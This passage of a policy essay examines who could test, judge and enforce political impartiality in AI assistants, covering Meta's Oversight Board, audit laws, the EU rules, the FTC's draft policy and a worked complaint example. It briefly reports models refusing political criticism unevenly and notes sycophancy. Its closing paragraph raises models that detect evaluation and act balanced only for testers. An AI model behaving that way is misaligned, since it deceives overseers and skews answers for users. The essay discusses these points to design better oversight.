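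Meta also controls much of what the board may examine. Users had been able to appeal decisions about individual posts for years before the board prepared to review account penalties. That review was a pilot planned for 2026, and it depended on Meta referring a case (Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board wants to expand its powers in 2026*). The board has no binding power over product design, such as how Meta's software ranks posts or chooses which reports a human will see. It examined the design of Community Notes only because Meta asked it to, and its opinion was advisory.

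### Extending the board's work to AI assistants

The board has been trying to apply its experience to AI companies since at least late 2025, when Carozza described talks with some of them as "really preliminary". Formal work for another company would require changes to the board's governing documents, which Meta had not agreed to as of April 2026. Meta has a commercial reason to hesitate, because board members have seen confidential details of its systems and the new clients would be its competitors.

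Board members have publicly argued for outside oversight of AI companies. In the Oversight Board's essay *Claude’s Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight*, board member Suzanne Nossel objects that Anthropic's document gives users no rights and has no procedure for settling conflicts between its aims. Yoshino and Lemos want AI companies to accept outside bodies that issue reasoned decisions, some of them binding. In October the board addressed AI developers directly in an open letter, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026). The members have an interest in finding new work and new funders, but a former OpenAI researcher has also cited the board as an example of the independent governance that AI companies need.

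The board can also study AI models without anyone's permission. In July 2026 it published tests of ten commercial models from six providers. The models refused 34 percent of requests for political criticism involving countries that restrict speech, compared with 14 percent for countries that protect it better, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Oversight Board Finds Higher AI Refusals Under Speech Restrictions*. This gap would be a concern under a rule that models should treat governments even-handedly. The figures do not show its cause. Developers might have trained the models to avoid legal trouble or to protect users who could face prosecution. The board could not order any developer to investigate.

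As of early December 2026, no AI developer is publicly known to have given the board authority over its models. If one did, the board's binding power would need a different form. Removing a post settles the dispute over that post, but an AI assistant writes a new answer each time. A ruling that one carbon tax summary was biased would change little unless the developer also had to revise its grading instructions or retrain the model. At Meta, the board can only recommend changes of that kind, and the company is free to refuse.

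## Who could interpret and enforce impartiality rules for AI assistants

No institution yet does for AI assistants what conduct commissions and advisory committees do for judges. Somebody would have to receive complaints, find breaches that nobody complains about, explain the rules in advance, decide disputed cases and impose remedies. Several existing bodies could take on one or two of these jobs. But recent American laws and bills providing for outside audits of AI developers deal mostly with safety, and only one of those described below covers political balance.

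### Receiving complaints

A complaint should probably go first to the developer, which can find the conversation and knows which version of the model produced the answer. Users unhappy with the developer's reply would need somewhere else to go. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer-protection agency, already takes reports of bad business practices, as do state attorneys general. These offices mostly handle fraud and false advertising, so they would have to learn how to test a language model.

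The bigger difficulty is volume. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. If one user in a million complained each week, it would receive 1,200 complaints a week, or about 62,000 a year, some 35 times the 1,786 that California's judicial conduct commission concluded in 2025. The commission has 29 authorised staff positions, so a body working at the same pace would need about 1,000 people for OpenAI's users alone. The complaint rate is only an assumption, and a single widely shared screenshot could prompt a year's worth of complaints in a week.

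AI models could do the first sorting by grouping complaints about the same question and setting aside those in which the user had asked for a one-sided answer. People would then have to check a random sample of the complaints set aside, as California's state auditor did with 40 that the commission had closed at intake. Grouping would also avoid one of the commission's failings, handling a dozen complaints about one judge separately.

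Complaints would be a skewed measure of an assistant's bias, because users who like a slanted answer have no reason to object to it. Organised groups could also file large numbers of complaints about answers they dislike.

Sampling avoids both problems. From a random sample of 1,000 answers, testers can estimate to within about three percentage points what share of all answers are lopsided, and the sample needn't be larger for a billion users than for a million. Testers and auditors would therefore do most of the work, and complaints would mainly help them choose which subjects to test.

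### Finding hidden breaches

Academic researchers already test assistants without waiting for complaints. In *Poli-Bias* (2026), models analysed legally equivalent scenarios about different countries, and some models treated the countries much less evenly than other models did. Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, tested nine models on 24 sensitive issues. In disputes between countries with different languages, the models tended to support the side whose language was used in the prompt, which a test in English alone would miss.

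Academics study models from outside the company, though, and the developer may have replaced a model by the time a paper about it appears. An auditor with a legal right of access could see more. The table lists the main laws and proposals that would grant such access.

| Law or proposal | Status | Who checks | Does it cover political impartiality? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Enacted in 2026 | Independent auditors | No, safety only |
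| New York Assembly bill 11636 | Introduced in July 2026 | Third-party verifiers | No, transparency and safety only |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, June 2026 | Licensed private verifiers | No, catastrophic risk only |
| Trump America AI Act | Draft bill, March 2026 | Third-party auditors | Yes, for "high-risk" systems |
| EU Digital Services Act | Strictest duties apply to ChatGPT from January 2027 | Independent auditors and researchers | Partly, through risks to elections and public debate |
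| EU AI Act | Enforceable against model developers since August 2026 | The EU's AI Office | Only if a slant amounts to a "systemic risk" |

The Illinois law is the only US AI law that requires outside audits, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). It requires auditors to be independent and gives them access to all the materials they need. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes it as a move from self-reporting to verification. The New York State Assembly (2026) is considering a similar step. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* explains that under the Great American AI Act, private verifiers would report offenders to attorneys general, who could take them to court. An impartiality audit could use the same procedures, but none of these three texts provides for one.

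The Trump America AI Act, proposed by Senator Marsha Blackburn, would require a yearly audit for "viewpoint discrimination or discrimination based on political affiliation", according to Fox Rothschild's *Trump America AI Act Bill Sets Direction for Future US AI Regulation* (2026). The requirement covers only high-risk systems, which may not include general-purpose chatbots. Blackburn's office also presented the audits one-sidedly, putting them under the heading "Protecting Conservatives" in *Blackburn Unveils National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). An auditor could apply the rule to bias in either direction, but would know which findings the sponsor hoped for.

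*EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules* (Schumacher, 2026) reported that on 31 August 2026 ChatGPT became the first AI chatbot to fall under the EU's Digital Services Act, a law on large online services. From January, OpenAI must assess risks to elections, public debate and media pluralism, undergo independent audits, and give approved researchers access to data, according to *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026).

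The designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for treating ordinary chat as a related system, but whether the duties extend that far is unsettled. If they don't, the rules would cover an answer about abortion that draws on a web search but might not cover the same answer given without one.

Auditors also need to be independent of the companies they audit. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, defines an independent outsider as someone with no financial dependence on the developer. An auditor who hopes the developer will rehire them hardly meets that definition. A regulator could instead choose the auditor and bill the developer.

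### Explaining the rule in advance

A panel funded by several developers could answer their questions about impartiality, much as an advisory committee answers a judge's questions about ethics, and publish its reasons. For example, a developer could ask whether its assistant may give more space to the side of the abortion debate that most medical associations support, which it now has to decide for itself. Such a panel would depend less on any one company than Meta's Oversight Board does. Its members would need to be open about their differing politics, and some would need to understand how developers train models.

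No such panel is publicly known to exist. The developers' documents differ, so the panel would have to interpret each one separately or persuade the companies to agree on a common minimum standard. If the panel gave all assistants a shared interpretation and got it wrong, every assistant would make the same mistake, and users could not avoid it by switching to another.

Panels of ordinary users could help by showing how answers look to the public. Florida's advisory committee had to guess what people would infer from a judge's Facebook friendships. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) describes a way to measure public reactions to AI responses. Researchers collected prompts on 20 political issues, many from real Reddit posts, with views ranging from strongly for to strongly against, and asked people whether they approved of an AI's response and whether it was fair.

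Equal approval from both sides is a useful measure of how neutral an answer looks, but an answer might get it while being inaccurate or saying too little for anyone to object to. User panels are therefore better suited to advising on a rule than to deciding cases under it.

### Deciding cases

A shared panel could also decide disputes, but only for developers that agreed to obey it. Public agencies do not need a developer's consent.

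In July 2026 the FTC proposed treating some political slant in AI systems as consumer deception. Its draft *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) relies on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. The FTC reasons that developers present their assistants as accurate, so a developer that secretly trains one to promote an ideology misleads its customers. The draft mentions "explicit and implicit claims of accuracy and neutrality", as quoted in TechFreedom's *Comments FTC AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026). As of early December, no final version is publicly known.

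The theory covers only deliberate steering, according to Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026). Errors caused by the limits of the technology do not count, and a developer can avoid liability by disclosing its aims prominently enough to change what users expect. The FTC would therefore have a weak case against a developer whose model picked up a slant by accident, unless the developer advertised the model as neutral while knowing it was not.

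State attorneys general can bring similar claims. In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, threatened Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta with such a claim. Their chatbots had allegedly put Donald Trump last when asked to rank the last five presidents on antisemitism, according to Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump*. Kelley Drye's *State AGs, and Mark Twain, Hold Companies Accountable for AI Use* reports that Bailey asked the companies whether they had ever had a policy of disfavouring people for their political affiliation. That is a sensible question for an investigator, but his case rested on a request for an opinion, and the politician ranked last belonged to his own party.

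A coalition of attorneys general opened a broader investigation of OpenAI in June 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026). The subpoena covers advertising, minors, health data and sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The list quoted from The Wall Street Journal in Political Wire's *OpenAI Investigated by State Attorneys General* (2026) does not include political slant, though a sycophantic model may well agree with its users' politics.

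Courts are a poor place for users to start, because someone who received a one-sided answer has usually suffered no loss that a court could compensate, and a lawsuit would cost far more than the answer was worth. Courts matter more as a check on agencies, since a developer accused of deception can ask a judge whether the agency has gone too far.

### Imposing remedies

The strongest legal powers over AI models belong to the EU's AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph 2026) describes a sequence in which the office can demand documents, then evaluate the model, and then require the developer to fix a problem or withdraw the model. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For withholding information or access, the limits are 1 percent or €7.5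 million. The Commission can also make a developer's promises legally binding, which would suit a developer that agrees to retrain and retest a model.

These powers mostly serve safety. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four risks that developers must always assess under the EU code: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Under the code, developers should also consider risks to democratic processes, non-discrimination and freedom of expression. A hidden bias in a model with hundreds of millions of users might count as such a risk, but fuller arguments for one side of a single issue almost certainly would not.

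The office is also short of staff. Christoph cites a report that recommended having at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The European Commission says it prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and use its formal powers only if those fail.

The FTC can order a company to stop deceiving customers, but generally can't fine one for a first violation of Section 5. A shared panel would have only the powers that developers gave it by contract. Developers could let it order a new test or the publication of a result, powers that Meta has not given its Oversight Board.

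### One complaint from start to finish

Suppose a user asks an assistant, "Should abortion be legal?" The assistant develops four arguments for keeping it legal in most cases and gives the other side one sentence. The user complains to the developer, which defends the answer. The user then takes the complaint to a panel shared by several developers.

The panel's staff read the conversation, with the user's permission, to check whether the user had asked for one side only. In this case the question was neutral, so they put it to the same version of the assistant 100 times, each time in a new conversation. Reviewers score how fully each answer makes the case for each side, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (thoroughly). The gap is the score for the "legal" side minus the score for the "illegal" side. If *s* is the standard deviation of the gaps, a measure of how much they vary, and *n* is the number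 of answers, the margin of error of the average gap is about:

1.96 × *s* / √*n*

If *s* is 1.5, 100 answers give a margin of 0.3. Suppose the panel announced in advance that an average gap of more than 0.5 in either direction breaks the rule. The table shows three possible results.

| Average gap | Likely range | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.2 to 0.4 | The user received an unusually poor answer |
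| 0.6 | 0.3 to 0.9 | Unclear, so the staff collect more answers |
| 1.4 | 1.1 to 1.7 | The assistant systematically favours one side on this question |

Suppose the average gap is 1.4. The staff repeat the test with other wordings, as *PoliticsBench* (2026) did, to check that the result does not depend on one phrase.

They then use paired prompts to look for the cause. In separate conversations, they ask for the strongest argument for keeping abortion legal in most cases and the strongest argument for making it illegal in most cases. They can add less direct pairs, such as "What do you think about protecting abortion rights?" and "What do you think about restricting abortion?", both from *From Constitutions to Control* (2026).

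If the two sets of answers score 5.9 and 5.8 on average, the assistant can argue either side well, and the fault is in its default behavior. If they score 5.9 and 4.5, it argues one side less well even when asked to. The staff should give a refusal the lowest score, because a test that ignored refusals could miss much of the problem. In *Poli-Bias*, excluding pairs with refusals or rejected premises substantially lowered the measured bias of two models.

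AI models would have to do most of the scoring, and their scores are only moderately reliable. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), three AI judges and three people rated the political lean of 100 answers. The correlation between the two groups' average ratings was 0.626, where 1 is a perfect match, but the researchers had chosen the kind of answer on which the AI judges agreed least. Human raters also disagree with each other. In *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025), an AI judge differed from a human rater about as much as two human raters differed from each other.

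Averaging over many answers reduces random scoring errors but not a bias that all the graders share. The panel should therefore ask people on both sides of the abortion debate to score some of the answers without seeing the AI's scores.

The remedy depends on what the tests show. For a single poor answer, a correction to the user is enough. If the assistant has a one-sided default, the developer can first rewrite its standing instructions, which may take only days. If that fails, or if the assistant argues worse for one side on request, the developer may have to retrain the model. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) used 3,240 new pairs of prompts in 60 categories when it tried to make a model more even-handed. After the fix, the staff would retest the assistant with prompts the developer had not seen.

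The developer should publish the result without waiting for the fix to work, so that users know about the tilt in the meantime. The panel would refer the case to a regulator for a possible penalty only if the developer had created the tilt deliberately, concealed it or failed to correct it in time. Fining developers for every tilt would discourage them from looking for bias in their own models.

### Objections

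People disagree about what is neutral, and a scoring system can hide that disagreement. The test above assumes that the abortion debate has two sides, "legal in most cases" and "illegal in most cases", as *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* does. Someone who would allow abortion until the twelfth week may not identify with either side. Equal fullness would also be the wrong standard for a question with a well-established factual answer, such as whether vaccines cause autism.

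A panel can't remove these disagreements, but it could publish the questions it treats as contested, the positions it compares and the gap it tolerates, and let critics challenge each choice.

Governments disagree about neutrality too. The FTC said that companies may be breaking the law if they train chatbots to avoid discriminating against groups of people (Rozen and Godoy, 2026, *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law*), while Colorado's AI law aims to prevent AI-driven discrimination. A developer that changes its model's answers to satisfy Colorado could therefore face an FTC claim for not telling users. Disclosing the change would make it easier to satisfy both, but Arnold & Porter notes that the draft leaves unclear how much disclosure would be enough.

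A more serious objection is that officials could use impartiality rules to control speech. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, argue that the government may not be the arbiter of truth. ZwillGen's *Truth Isn’t a Factory Setting* (2026) adds that the FTC's proposal misunderstands how companies build AI systems and what "accurate" means for those systems. Techdirt's *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026) compares the proposal to the FTC's 1978 attempt to limit television advertising of sugary food to children, after which Congress cut the agency's powers.

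Arnold & Porter expects the FTC to reply that it would punish only misleading commercial statements, which the First Amendment does not protect. That is a good answer if a company advertises a neutral assistant and secretly builds a partisan one. It is weaker if the agency infers a promise of neutrality from users' general expectations and then decides for itself what neutrality means. The International Center for Law & Economics objects that the draft largely avoids the question of when an AI provider's conduct is protected speech.

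The FTC's independence is also in doubt. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* notes that the agency's two Republican commissioners approved the draft as directed by an executive order, and that commissioners whom the president can remove at will are likely to follow the president's priorities.

The best protection is to keep officials from deciding what is neutral. Developers would write and publish their own rules, an independent panel would interpret them, and a public agency would act only against a developer that broke its published promise or lied about its test results. A developer could offer a conservative or progressive assistant as long as it said so openly.

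This arrangement does not remove the danger, because an agency would still choose whom to investigate, and an investigation is expensive even for a company that wins. If the agency had to base each case on a finding the panel had already published, it would be harder to single out a developer for one unwelcome answer. But politicians would then have a reason to seek influence over the panel, so no government or company should be able to appoint most of its members or replace them all at once.

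Developers could also train models to pass the test. The EU code lists a model's ability to detect that it is being evaluated as a possible source of risk, and a model with that ability might give balanced answers to testers and slanted ones to everyone else. Testers can make this harder by using real users' wording and changing the questions often. Comparing the test results with a random sample of real conversations, stripped of personal details, would be more reliable, but an auditor would need the developer's cooperation or a law that compels it.
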